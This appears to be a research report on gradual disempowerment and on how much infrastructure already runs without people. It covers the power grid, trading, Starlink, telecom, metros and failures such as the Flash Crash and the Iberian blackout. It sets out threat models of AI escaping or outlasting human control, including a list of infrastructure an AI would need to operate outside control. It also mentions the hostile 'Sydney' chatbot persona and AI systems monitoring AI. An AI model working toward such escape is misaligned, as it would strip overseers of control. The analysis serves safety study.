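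Recent labour data support part of this. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) discusses research that found job losses mainly in occupations where AI replaces what people do, but stable or growing employment where AI supports people's judgement. The losses affect workers early in their careers, who would otherwise gain the experience needed to supervise AI later.

Culture has also depended on people, because ideas need people to believe them and pass them on. An ideology that ruined its followers therefore tended to disappear with them, which roughly limited the harm it could do. If AI systems write, select and increasingly consume cultural material, a harmful idea could spread without needing any human community to survive.

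The paper's early example is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. People posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and these accounts entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in models from other companies. Sydney did little harm, and people spread the story because they found it entertaining. It is evidence that AI models can pick up a cultural pattern, but not that the pattern can survive without human interest.

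Governments have needed taxes, soldiers and officials from their citizens. Rulers who wanted an educated workforce and a motivated army had reasons to build schools and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues write that authoritarian governments' investment in education in South Korea and Taiwan helped bring about democracy two generations later. Even a dictator relies on police officers who might refuse an order. A government that taxed AI companies, policed with machines and used software to draft its laws would depend much less on its citizens. Elections could continue while politicians asked AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law meant.

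Rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue, are the best available comparison. They can buy the loyalty of elites and the army without taxing the public, and they tend to be less accountable as a result. This makes it credible that governments tend to listen less to citizens they don't need. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so a government that stops needing its citizens' money does not inevitably stop listening to them. Norway still needs their labour, though, and no historical case shows what happens when a state needs neither their money nor their labour.

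People may also lose influence before AI can replace them outright. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes a likely intermediate stage in which people working alone compete against teams of people and AI assistants. If the teams are more efficient but their output systematically departs from what people working alone would have valued, important work will drift away from human values even though a person is involved in all of it.

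### Can one institution correct another?

In a healthy society, governments regulate companies, voters replace governments, and public opinion influences both. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these connections, which might be expected to stop the drift, can also spread harmful influence. For decades the tobacco industry used its profits to shape laws and public attitudes. AI companies with far larger profits could do the same, then use favourable laws to grow further.

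A remedy can also move the problem elsewhere. Suppose automation eliminates most wages, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. This solves the immediate problem of poverty, but citizens who used to fund the government now depend on it to keep paying them. They therefore have less leverage over the government when they most need it to represent them.

The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. The society they describe slides towards disaster without serious opposition. Jedlička argues that people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight over it, often before a technology has fully arrived. He draws on the historian Alex Roland's account of military technology, in which an invention makes something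 possible but people decide whether to pursue it.

This is a strong objection to any claim that disempowerment is inevitable, but it does not show that the opposition would win. The argument about dependence also gives reason to worry that opposition could come too late. General strikes work because the economy needs workers, and mass protests work partly because soldiers may refuse to break them up. Both would become less effective as automation advanced. People would therefore have the best chance of changing course early, when the harm was still modest and the case for acting was hardest to make.

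### When going back becomes too costly

People who don't act early may find that they can no longer do without automation. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes this as a cycle. A company first uses AI for emails and paperwork, then to run projects and departments, and eventually to manage supply chains too complicated for any person. The faster pace then requires still more AI to keep up. In time, people's livelihoods depend on the automated systems and the skills needed to replace them have faded, which the paper calls "irreversible entanglement". A country that removed AI from its military could likewise be outmatched.

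Suppose a supermarket chain lets software forecast demand and order stock. The forecasts are good, so the chain closes most of its warehouses and keeps two days' food instead of ten. The employees who used to place orders retire. Each step saves money. The chain can still switch off the software, but if it did, its shelves would be empty by the end of the week. It gave up its fallback when it closed the warehouses, probably without anyone discussing the override.

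In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano gave two reasons why people might eventually be unable to undo such changes: they would have no alternative to the automated system, and the system would be powerful enough to stop them. The first reason is enough for the unplanned scenario, even if the system never resists.

*The enrichment paradox* (2026) models the loss of skill mathematically, assuming that people need some existing ability in order to learn, need practice, and forget what they don't use. Under these assumptions, ability can fall so far that practice no longer restores it, because there is too little left to build on. In the model, people remain capable until AI reaches about 0.85 on a scale of capability, and then their skills collapse. Doing 20% of tasks without AI preserves most of their ability, and occasional AI failures also help by forcing people to practise.

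The assumptions are reasonable, and there is measured evidence of skill loss in some professions. But the exact threshold comes from the equations, and nobody knows where a real society would fall on that scale. The same caution applies even more to the simulation in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026). In it, institutions lose the capacity to recover within 15 to 20 years, or within 25 to 35 years if they adopt standard safeguards. These figures are not a forecast, but they illustrate how a safeguard might delay a decline without preventing it.

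The argument from entanglement also has a weakness. Hendrycks and his co-authors compare AI to the power grid, which nobody can shut off without immense damage, but people have not lost control of the grid. Engineers replace power stations one at a time, regulators change the rules, and voters argue about the bills. A society that cannot stop a system may still be able to redirect it piece by piece, which is the more useful power for most purposes. Entanglement would remove that power too only if people could no longer understand the parts, replace them, or agree on what to change.

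### Would trustworthy AI advisers solve the problem?

AI might help people to keep these abilities. On the optimistic view, if everyone had a competent and honest AI adviser, people would notice that they were losing influence and correct the drift in time. They could ask what a new law would do, or how a company's software had changed over ten years, and get a clear answer.

Good advice would probably solve the problem of noticing, but the two firms in the game can already see that they would earn more if they both kept their reviews. An honest adviser to either firm would still recommend dropping its own. Advisers would have to help their clients reach and enforce agreements, which is harder. They might be good at this, since software could negotiate on behalf of thousands of companies at once and check their records much more cheaply than human inspectors can.

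Kulveit and colleagues similarly suggest AI delegates that represent people's interests faithfully and can keep up with automated competitors, along with better tools for forecasting and bargaining. They present these as subjects for research and acknowledge that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

The AI advisers would also have to be trustworthy. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* describes how organisations increasingly use AI to monitor AI as people become less able to verify what AI systems do. A voter who needs an adviser to understand a law cannot easily tell whether the adviser has described it fairly, except by asking another adviser. A second opinion from a rival developer's system would help, unless both systems had learned the same mistake from the same data.

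## How much of the world's infrastructure runs itself today?

Software already runs much of the world's infrastructure from minute to minute, and in electricity it has done so for decades. Little of this software is AI in the modern sense. How automated a system looks depends on the timescale. A power grid can run for ten seconds without human help, but keeping it running for ten years takes people to fuel it, repair it and replace much of its equipment.

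### The electricity grid, second by second

A power grid's wires store almost no energy, so power stations have to generate electricity at the moment customers use it. The large generators on a grid all turn in step. For this reason NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grids, compares a grid to a single large machine in its *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021). The machine's speed sets the grid's frequency, which is normally 60 hertz (cycles per second) in North America and 50 in Europe. When customers draw more power than the stations supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls.

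Suppose a power station fails and the grid suddenly loses 1,000 megawatts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Grids lose generators of one size or another every day. The response has several overlapping stages:

1. In the first few seconds, the missing power comes from the motion of the remaining generators. As these heavy machines slow down, their energy flows into the grid. Engineers call this inertia. It needs no controller, but it can only slow the fall in frequency.
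2. Also within seconds, governors on the generators sense the lower speed and let in more steam, water or fuel, much as cruise control gives a car more power on a hill. Electric motors slow down too, and so use less electricity. In NERC's example from the western grid, the frequency reaches its lowest point about ten seconds after the failure.
3. If the frequency falls to a preset danger level, relays cut off blocks of customers within seconds or less. They act as a circuit breaker that blacks out some customers to save the rest.
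4. Over the next one to ten minutes, a system called automatic generation control brings the frequency back to 60. A computer in each control area works out how far the area is out of balance and sends new instructions to its power stations.
5. From about ten minutes onwards, operators bring in fresh reserves so that the grid can survive another failure.

The computers have to work out which area should make up the loss. The frequency is practically the same everywhere on the grid, so it can't show whose power station failed. Each area therefore combines it with a second measurement, the power flowing across the area's borders. Leaving out small corrections for meters and clocks, the formula is:

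area's error = (actual exports − scheduled exports) + K × (frequency − 60)

K is the number of megawatts the area should contribute for each hertz of error. Suppose the failed station is in area A, and the grid's automatic response leaves the frequency at 59.95 hertz, which is 0.05 hertz too low. Area A and its neighbour B each have a K of 500, so the equipment in each area has contributed 500 × 0.05, or 25 megawatts.

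Neither area's computer needs information about where the failure happened. Area B is now exporting 25 megawatts more than scheduled. Its error is 25 − 25 = 0, so its computer leaves the extra power flowing. Area A has lost 1,000 megawatts and made up only 25, so it is importing 975 more than scheduled. Its error is −975 − 25 = −1,000, which matches the amount it lost, and its computer signals its other stations to generate that much more.

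No person could run this loop by hand. Control-room computers typically collect new readings every two to six seconds. If the frequency reaches its lowest point after ten seconds, an operator might have four seconds left to work out the shortfall and divide it among hundreds of power stations. Solar panels and batteries could shorten this time, because they connect to the grid through electronics and may have no natural inertia. Engineers can program them to imitate inertia, with varying success.

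People control the grid in slower ways. They choose the target frequency, the level at which relays cut off customers, and the size of the reserves, and dispatchers can adjust power stations manually in the minutes after a failure. An engineer could also override the governors by disabling them, but nobody could do their work instead.

When a tree falls on a power line, protection relays typically disconnect the line in about a tenth of a second, using limits that engineers set beforehand. In US wholesale electricity markets, software compares power stations' offers with expected demand about every five minutes and sets how much each station should produce, though grid operators can overrule it.

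### Trading in microseconds

Share trading is faster still. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) recounts that by the late 2000s, high-frequency trading firms had taken over most market making, which means continuously offering to buy and sell shares and profiting from the difference between the two prices. When a share's price changes, one firm's software races to update its offers before other firms' software can trade at the old price. These races last microseconds, or millionths of a second. Every firm has to pay for speed or lose money to those that do, much like the two firms that both drop human review.

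Algorithms of all kinds traded 92% of US share volume in 2019, according to *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (2025). The high-frequency share is less certain. WatersTechnology's *Four years of academic study on HFT yields complicated results* puts it at just over half in the United States and 24% to 43% in Europe. But the European range comes from a study of 100 stocks in May 2013, according to CMS's *ESMA* (2014), a law firm's summary. Public trading data don't identify high-frequency firms, so Ibikunle, Moews and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading*, trained software to recognise the firms' activity from 2009 Nasdaq records that did identify them. They applied it to more than 8,000 US stocks from 2010 to 2023 and found that high-frequency market making held up well during the COVID-19 crisis, which is some evidence that fast trading doesn't always fail under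 prolonged stress.

People have kept a larger role at the end of the trading day. The AMF, the French financial regulator, finds that high-frequency traders dominate continuous trading but banks account for most of the turnover at the close. The close makes up about a third of turnover in the largest French shares.

Trading algorithms act too fast for people to approve each trade, but people can stop the trading. Firms can withdraw their orders, and exchanges can suspend trading in one share or the whole market. Firms also program checks that block an unacceptable order before it reaches the exchange. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, has issued guidance on these checks because national supervisors had been enforcing them differently.

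### Satellites that avoid collisions by themselves

SpaceX's Starlink, a satellite internet service, had more than 10,000 satellites in orbit by June 2026. In a filing to the US communications regulator, SpaceX (2026) reported that its first-generation satellites made 65,137 avoidance manoeuvres and its second-generation satellites made 142,015 between December 2025 and May 2026. That is 207,152 in total, or one every 76 seconds. A Starlink satellite moves when the estimated probability of a collision exceeds 3 in 10 million. The usual industry threshold is 1 in 10,000, more than 300 times higher, so most operators would have ignored many of these encounters.

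The satellites start these manoeuvres automatically, but people could probably still approve them. SpaceX averages about 47 an hour, so if each review took ten minutes, eight people on duty at any time could review them all. Checking the encounters that turned out to be harmless would take more people. Automation mainly saves work here, unlike on the grid, where it does something people can't.

That could change, because SpaceX has applied to expand the constellation to 100,000 satellites. The space safety specialist Tommaso Sgobba says in *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* (Pultarova, 2026) that doubling the satellites in the same orbits roughly quadruples the number of pairs that could collide. Ten times as many satellites would create about a hundred times as many pairs, and if manoeuvres increased in proportion, SpaceX would need around 800 reviewers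 on duty at any time.

Automatic avoidance also leaves some risk. Hugh Lewis, a professor of astronautics, told Pultarova that each manoeuvre reduces the chance of a collision to about one in a million, and that Starlink could reach a million manoeuvres in total by June 2027. Those figures imply one expected collision. This is probably too pessimistic, since SpaceX's satellites already manoeuvre when the risk is below one in a million. But Lewis is right that many negligible risks can add up to a serious one. Sgobba adds that unpredictable air drag makes the estimates very inaccurate, so satellites often waste fuel avoiding collisions that would not have happened.

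### Telecom networks and cloud computing

Telecom companies measure their automation on a scale from Level 0 (manual) to Level 5 (fully autonomous), set by the industry association TM Forum. At Level 4, according to Telecoms Tech News' *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* (2026), software monitors the network, diagnoses a problem, chooses a remedy and applies it, while people still set the objective. The rating covers one kind of task in one part of a network.

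Certain weather bends radio signals and disrupts wireless broadband. The Australian operator NBN Co has a system that predicts the disruption, finds the cause, makes a correction and reverses it if necessary. People intervene only when something unusual happens.

By June 2026, 17 operators had earned 40 such ratings between them. Whole networks are much less automated. In a TM Forum survey reported in Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks*, 21% of respondents put their company at Level 3 or above, up from 19% a year earlier. TM Forum places most operators between Levels 2 and 3, but a study by the consultancy Accenture puts 79% of operators at Level 0 or 1. The gap suggests the levels are partly a matter of opinion. In Fierce Network's *How automated are operator networks today* (2026), executives from the network software company Blue Planet say operators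 exaggerate their progress in public.

T-Mobile's automated network adjusted its antennas around 30,000 times during a severe US winter storm in January 2026 to keep customers connected. China Mobile reports that Level 4 operations have reduced its back-office maintenance workforce by more than 30%. People still handle the exceptions. A research firm that tracks 50 operators found none that had removed human reviewers from this work.

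Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, automate more of their routine work. Their software assigns jobs to machines, restarts them elsewhere when a machine fails, and adds capacity when demand rises, usually within seconds or minutes. In 2018 Google let an AI system control the cooling in some of its data centres. The system read thousands of sensors every five minutes and adjusted the equipment. Staff could return to the ordinary controls at any time, a usable fallback that the grid's governors lack.

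### Trains, ports, aircraft and government offices

Driverless metros are the clearest case of automation that the public uses every day. UITP's *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025) counts 2,279 km of lines in 60 cities that could run without staff on board at the end of 2023. These lines made up 11% of the world's metro length, and their total length had grown by 75% in three years. RATP Dev's *Unlocking the Full Potential of Automated Metro*, a 2026 study by a metro operator, cites a projection that this network will double by 2030. Control room staff can stop the trains, and a stationary train is usually safe, so the override is fairly easy to use.

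Ports have automated less. Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Automated Container Terminals, 2025* finds some automation at 76 of about 850 main container terminals, or 9%. Fifty of these automate only the cranes that stack containers in the yard. The other 26, about 3% of the total, also automate the vehicles that carry containers. In the most advanced terminals, the cranes that unload the ships are automated or remotely controlled. The same source's *Cumulative Number of Automated Terminals and Automated Surface* reports that this group has grown fastest since 2021.

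Many airliners fly most of a route on autopilot and can land themselves at suitably equipped airports. They still carry at least two pilots, and human controllers direct the traffic. Aviation shows that a highly automated industry can keep paying people who could take over, at least while regulators require it.

Public administration has no equivalent of the metro statistics, because governments don't count automated decisions in a common way. Many tax offices calculate routine bills automatically, and speed cameras can start the process of issuing a fine. German law allows a fully automated administrative decision where a specific law permits it and an official would have had no discretion. EU data protection law generally restricts decisions with legal effects that a machine makes alone. Where such decisions are allowed, people are often entitled to ask for human review. These decisions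 are rarely urgent, so there is usually time to correct them, but people may have trouble discovering a mistake and finding an official who can change the result.

| System | What runs without a person | Speed | Who can override it | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid protection | Disconnecting faulty equipment | About a tenth of a second | Engineers, by setting limits in advance | Nearly every grid |
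| Grid frequency control | Balancing supply and demand | Seconds to minutes | Dispatchers, after the first stages | Whole grids, some covering many countries |
| Power market dispatch | Choosing each station's output | About 5 minutes | Grid operators | A region or country |
| Share trading | Quoting, buying and selling | Microseconds | Trading firms, exchanges and regulators | 92% of US volume in 2019 |
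| Starlink | Avoiding collisions | One manoeuvre every 76 seconds | SpaceX | Over 10,000 satellites |
| Telecom networks | Selected repairs and adjustments | Depends on the task | Network staff | 40 Level 4 ratings at 17 operators |
| Cloud computing | Assigning and restarting jobs | Seconds to minutes | The cloud company | Customers worldwide |
| Driverless metros | Driving the trains | Continuous | Control-room staff | 11% of metro length in 2023 |
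| Container ports | Stacking, and sometimes carrying | Continuous | Terminal staff | 9% of main terminals |
| Airliners | Most of the flying, some landings | Many times a second | The pilots | Nearly all airliners |
| Public decisions | Routine bills, fines and payments | Instant to several weeks | Officials and courts | Varies by country |

In nearly every row, somebody has the authority and the means to intervene. Some smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, are an exception. The time to intervene is short mainly in electricity and trading, and trading can usually stop while people investigate. Frequency control comes closest to the autopilot scenario because it acts faster than people can and has no fallback.

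### Many owners and no common controller

No single controller connects these systems. SpaceX often struggles even to exchange information with other satellite operators. It complains that many of them don't publish their planned trajectories or reliable contact details, and that Chinese and Russian operators often share neither. When SpaceX can't reach an operator, it moves its own satellite to avoid a collision. Cooperating operators may agree that a satellite passing through Starlink's orbits must move well in advance, and that SpaceX will act closer to the encounter if the danger remains.

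Connecting automated systems is difficult even within one company. In TM Forum's *How telcos worldwide are implementing AN*, a survey of people at 80 companies, 60% of respondents rate automation across different parts of their network as very challenging. Their old equipment doesn't work well together, and each department stores its data separately. A single system running the world's infrastructure would face the same problem across thousands of companies, many of which would not want to join.

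These obstacles matter less for the unplanned form of the scenario, which requires systems to depend on one another but not to share a controller. Much of this dependence already exists. Telecom networks need electricity, grid operators need telecom networks, and banks, shops and government offices rent computers from the same few cloud companies. A fault can therefore spread between systems whose owners have had no contact with each other.

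### The work that still needs people

Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure that an advanced AI system would need in order to operate worldwide outside human control: data centres, communication networks, power, production and autonomous robots. Some of these might be enough for it to survive in one region. Gruetzemacher drew up the list to identify what people could shut off in an emergency, but it also helps to show how much of the world can run without people.

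Data centres and networks are highly automated, but people still maintain the hardware. Software can move a job away from a failed machine, but a technician has to replace the machine. Crews on ships repair undersea internet cables, which suffer roughly 150 to 200 faults a year. Starlink satellites are designed to last about five years, so a constellation of 10,000 needs around 2,000 replacements a year. If people stopped building and launching them, the constellation would disappear even if its collision-avoidance software kept working.

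Power stations need fuel as well as repairs. A typical nuclear reactor has to shut down every 18 to 24 months so that workers can refuel it. Large transformers, which raise and lower voltage, require a lot of skilled manual work, and utilities often wait more than two years for a new one. The governors can respond to the loss of a generator in seconds, but people have to order and install a replacement.

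Production depends on especially long supply chains. The most advanced chips require lithography machines, which print the circuits and which only the Dutch company ASML makes. ASML buys specialised parts from thousands of suppliers. An automated economy would need to reproduce this whole chain, including the mines, chemical plants and construction companies, before it could make the chips for its own controllers.

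Some factories run for long periods without staff. The Japanese company Fanuc has used robots to build other robots for years, and some of its production lines run unattended for weeks. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in operation at the end of 2024, but this figure doesn't show how many worked without people nearby. Most industrial robots repeat a narrow set of movements in a space that engineers have arranged for them. People still install and repair them, and reprogram them for new products.

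The robots are therefore the weakest part of Gruetzemacher's list. A machine that welds identical car doors all day can't find a broken cable in a flooded street. Even driverless metros employ many people. RATP Dev reports that automation shifts work towards maintenance, control rooms and helping passengers.

### How much skilled work can AI agents do?

Much of the remaining human work happens at a computer, where engineers write the control software, investigate unusual faults and plan repairs. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little or no supervision, are improving quickly at this kind of work.

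The research organisation METR measures AI agents by their *time horizon*, the length of task that an agent completes half the time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) explains that METR has 228 software tasks and measures the length of each by estimating how long it would take a professional engineer. GPT-4, released in 2023, had a horizon of 4 minutes. By 2026, according to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), the best horizons exceeded ten hours. METR cautions that its present tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

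*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) stresses that the hours in a time horizon are those a human expert would need. An agent may finish sooner, but one with a ten-hour horizon fails half the time on tasks of that length. A ten-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent can be left alone for ten hours. At an 80% success rate, horizons are several times shorter. The estimates also depend on the statistical method, and *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* finds an alternative to METR's that predicts success better overall.

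Horizons have doubled about every four months since 2023. At that rate, a ten-hour horizon would grow to a 40-hour working week in eight months and a 2,000-hour working year in about two and a half years. This is only an extrapolation, but most power stations take much longer than that to plan and build.

*CUA-SWE* (2026) tests agents on software tasks that also require them to use a computer by looking at the screen. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, completed 59.9% of the tasks, averaging 7.2 minutes of working time per completed task.

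Whether 60% is enough depends on how easily somebody can detect and correct a failure. If a job has five tasks in a row and an agent has a 60% chance of completing each, the agent finishes the whole job only about 8% of the time. If a test catches every failure and the agent can try each task up to three times, with the same chance of success each time, it finishes about 72% of the time.

*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* notes that software developers can often copy a software environment, test an agent's work in it and reset it after a mistake. An agent that controls a live substation can't reset a transformer it has destroyed. Operators can rehearse in a simulation, but some faults that occur won't have been simulated. This difference between software and physical equipment helps explain why AI may take over the office work of running infrastructure well before the physical work.

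### How close is the autopilot scenario?

Some parts of this scenario have existed for decades. The power grid already depends on automatic control loops to do work that no person could do, although people can still redirect the grid one part at a time.

Automating the decisions that infrastructure operators make is much closer than fully automating the physical economy. Within a few years, a telecom company could plausibly leave nearly all routine network decisions to software, with a small staff to set objectives and handle exceptions. The company would keep its ability to override the software as long as those staff could understand the exceptions. If it dismissed everyone who knew how to run the network manually, it would lose its fallback.

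Today, no single controller runs the world's systems, and no automated economy can maintain itself. The lack of a self-maintaining economy is good evidence that an AI system could not currently do without people. It is weaker evidence that people will remain in control, because the autopilot scenario doesn't require machines to do all the work. Millions of technicians could keep replacing cables and transformers where the software sends them, while nobody could in practice change what the whole system was doing.

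The technicians would have some leverage, since the system would decay if they stopped working. But the decay could take months or years, and they would need to act together across many companies and countries. Their families would depend on the same electricity and food deliveries, so a strike would hurt them too, perhaps long before it changed anything.

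## What happened when automated systems got beyond their operators' reach?

Automated systems have already run without effective human control, for periods ranging from a few minutes to several years. Six well-documented cases come from finance, electricity, aviation, computing and government. In five, people with the authority to act lacked the time, the means or a workable fallback. In the sixth, officials had all three but let the system keep running.

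### Faster than anyone could respond

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and then largely recovered in little more than half an hour, an episode known as the Flash Crash. At 2:32 pm, an investment fund began selling $4.1 billion of E-Minis, futures contracts that follow the S&P 500 share index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the fund had set its algorithm to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

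This rule treats trading volume as a sign of how many buyers there are, and that sign can be badly wrong. Suppose traders exchange 10,000 contracts in a minute, so the algorithm sells 900 in the next. If high-frequency firms then pass the same contracts back and forth until volume reaches 30,000, the algorithm sells 2,700, although no new buyer has appeared. Something similar happened that afternoon. High-frequency firms bought from the fund at first, then sold heavily, then traded the contracts among themselves. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the fund had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45. Long-term investors as a group had sold about 80,000 and bought only 50,000.

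At 2:45:28, a circuit breaker at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Selling eased, buyers returned and the price began to rise. The fund's algorithm kept selling until 2:51, even as the price rose.

The missing condition was time. As with the gas vessels, people had exercised control in advance, here by installing the circuit breaker, but it covered only the E-Mini. Many individual shares kept falling after the E-Mini began to recover, and regulators suspected that inconsistent rules made this worse. Euromoney's *FX comment* explains that the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in volatile shares, but no other exchange did. According to ForexLive's *CFTC SEC panel issues report on May 6 flash crash* (2010), the New York Stock Exchange's public price quotes for 1,665 securities were also at least 5 to 20 seconds late, and the fall erased $862 billion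 of share value in 20 minutes. That evening, the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 of the most extreme trades, a kind of reversal that is possible in few physical systems.

A committee advising the regulators concluded that the pause had worked well. But according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, it warned that five seconds might be too short if major news were driving prices. In 2010 the companies behind the shares were worth about as much at 2:46 as at 2:30, so buyers had good reason to return.

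The Spanish and Portuguese grids also had automatic protection on 28 April 2025, but engineers had designed it for a different fault. Operators have to control a grid's voltage as well as its frequency. Power stations and large coils called shunt reactors can hold the voltage down by absorbing reactive power. If the voltage at a power station rises too far, a relay disconnects the station to protect the equipment. The station can then no longer help hold the grid's voltage down, so the voltage rises further and the next station may disconnect too.

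ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), from the association of European grid operators, and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* give the following sequence.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:22 | Power flows oscillate twice. Operators calm them by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, which also raises the voltage |
| 12:32:00 | Voltage begins to climb at many points in the grid |
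| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, removing 355 megawatts of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 megawatts disconnect near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 megawatts begin to disconnect across several regions |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects and the grid collapses |

The grid lost step with Europe only 22 seconds after the transformer failed, which was too little time for operators to detect the problem and act. At 12:32, about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected. Operators had to connect the rest by hand, and they had switched some of it off only minutes earlier, when the voltage was low. According to pv magazine, they also had no live display of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what power stations were supplying.

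The automatic defences cut off customers when the frequency fell, as designed, but doing so tends to raise the voltage rather than lower it.

More than 50 million people lost power. Operators rebuilt the grid using electricity from France and Morocco and from power stations that can start without an outside supply. Several of the local restarts failed, so those regions had to wait for power from their neighbours. Telephone failures at power companies caused further delay. Portugal's grid was fully working again at 12:22 am and Spain's at about 4 am, more than 15 hours after the collapse.

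The Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), had argued that its reactors worked correctly and that power stations had failed to control the voltage as the rules required. The European panel agreed that some power stations had fallen short, but it also faulted Spain for letting its main grid run at up to 435 kilovolts, against 420 elsewhere in Europe, which left little or no margin before stations disconnected. British energy researchers write in UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* that the conditions "should not have been unexpected or unmanageable".

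The panel recommends, among other remedies, that grid operators switch shunt reactors automatically. This is sensible because nobody can carry out such a response by hand in 22 seconds, but it also removes one more manual task from the control room.

### A switch without a fallback

Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX had two working switches that could stop MCAS, a program that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time and moved the nose by tilting the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. The cut-out switches disconnected the stabiliser's electric motor, and pilots could then move the stabiliser by turning a wheel by hand.

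On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A supplier had miscalibrated a sensor, according to Aviation Week's *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis*, and MCAS, an automated flight-control system, repeatedly pushed the nose down. The pilots did not use the cut-out switches. They had probably never heard of MCAS, which was largely unknown before the accident, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*. The day before, a different crew with a third pilot in the cockpit had met the same fault on the same aircraft, used the switches and landed safely.

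The pilots of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 did use the switches. *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines*, a page by the French accident investigator BEA, summarises the flight of 10 March 2019.

- **05:38** The aircraft takes off. Within moments the left sensor is wrong, and it soon reads 74.5 degrees while the right one reads about 15.
- **About 05:40** MCAS pushes the nose down for nine seconds.
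- **05:40:22** MCAS pushes the nose down again. The captain counters it with an electric switch, and the crew moves the cut-out switches.
- **05:40:43** MCAS sends a third command, but the stabiliser does not move.
- **05:43:21** With the motor back on, MCAS pushes the nose down a fourth time.
- **05:43:44** The recordings end as the aircraft dives into the ground, killing all 157 people on board.

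The cut-out had therefore stopped MCAS by the third command. But the stabiliser was still pointing the nose down, and the captain was pulling on the control column with 80 pounds (about 36 kg) of force to stay level. AVweb's *Report At Odds With Claim That Ethiopian Pilots Followed Boeing Guidance* recounts that at 05:41:46 the captain asked whether the trim was working, and the first officer said it was not. The Ethiopian interim report concluded that the trim wheel would not turn above 220 knots with the stabiliser so far out of position, and the aircraft was flying at more than 340 knots. The crew then restored power to the motor, presumably to move the stabiliser electrically, and this let MCAS act again.

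The crew had authority and a means of stopping the program, but the fallback failed and they had little time to find another. Investigators disagree about how much the pilots contributed to the crash. The Ethiopian report gives MCAS as the only probable cause. BEA accepts the role of MCAS but adds that the crew left the engines at take-off thrust and used the electric switch too little, so the forces became unmanageable. US investigators similarly believe that a crew following the existing procedures could have recovered.

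They may be right, but overriding the system was still difficult for the pilots. A stall warning shook the captain's control column for most of the flight, and the first officer had only 300 hours of flying experience. After the Lion Air crash, regulators had told airlines to give pilots written instructions but required no formal training. Ethiopian Airlines sent the instructions through an app that, BEA says, could not show whether pilots had understood them.

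The people on the two flights never regained control, but regulators kept the system from endangering anyone else by grounding the whole fleet within three days of the second crash. In the United States, the fleet stayed grounded for 20 months while Boeing changed MCAS to compare readings from both sensors. The grounding was expensive for Boeing and its customers but bearable for passengers, because fewer than 400 of these aircraft were in service and airlines had thousands of others.

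### Operators locked out by their own systems

During an outage on 4 October 2021, Facebook engineers could not reach the equipment they needed to repair. According to Facebook (2021), the outage began when a routine maintenance command disconnected all the company's data centres. The command was meant to assess the capacity of the network joining them. An auditing program should have blocked the command but had a bug.

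A second automatic rule then made things worse. Facebook's DNS servers, which convert web names into numerical addresses, withdrew from the internet whenever they lost contact with the data centres. This helps when one server has a bad connection, because users can reach another instead. That day every server lost contact at once, so they all withdrew, even though they still worked.

Engineers normally fixed such faults remotely, but their usual access depended on the broken network, their backup access was also down, and the loss of DNS had disabled many of their tools for investigating outages. Facebook had to send people to the data centres, where locked doors and routers designed to resist tampering slowed them down. The outage lasted about six hours, according to Richard (2022), *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously*, a talk by an engineer at Meta, Facebook's parent company.

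Restarting was also dangerous because electricity use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and a sudden rise could have damaged equipment or crashed the services again. Facebook had often rehearsed losing a data centre or a whole region, though never the entire backbone, and its staff used that experience to restore services gradually. The company later declined to tell Communications of the ACM more about the command or the bug, so outsiders have to rely almost entirely on its own account.

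Facebook defended the security measures that had delayed its engineers, arguing that better daily protection is worth a slower recovery on rare occasions. That is probably true for a social network. The trade-off is harder for a system that controls a power grid or a water supply, because security measures that keep attackers away from a controller can also keep out the people who need to stop it. The company has since extended its rehearsals, and Meta's *Lights Out, Systems On* (2026) describes drills for data centres that lose power without warning.

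Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud company, had a problem on 19 and 20 October 2025 because two copies of the same program interfered with each other. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, one program regularly wrote a new plan listing the addresses that customers should use to reach DynamoDB, a database service. Three copies of a second program, which ran independently in case one failed, applied the latest plan.

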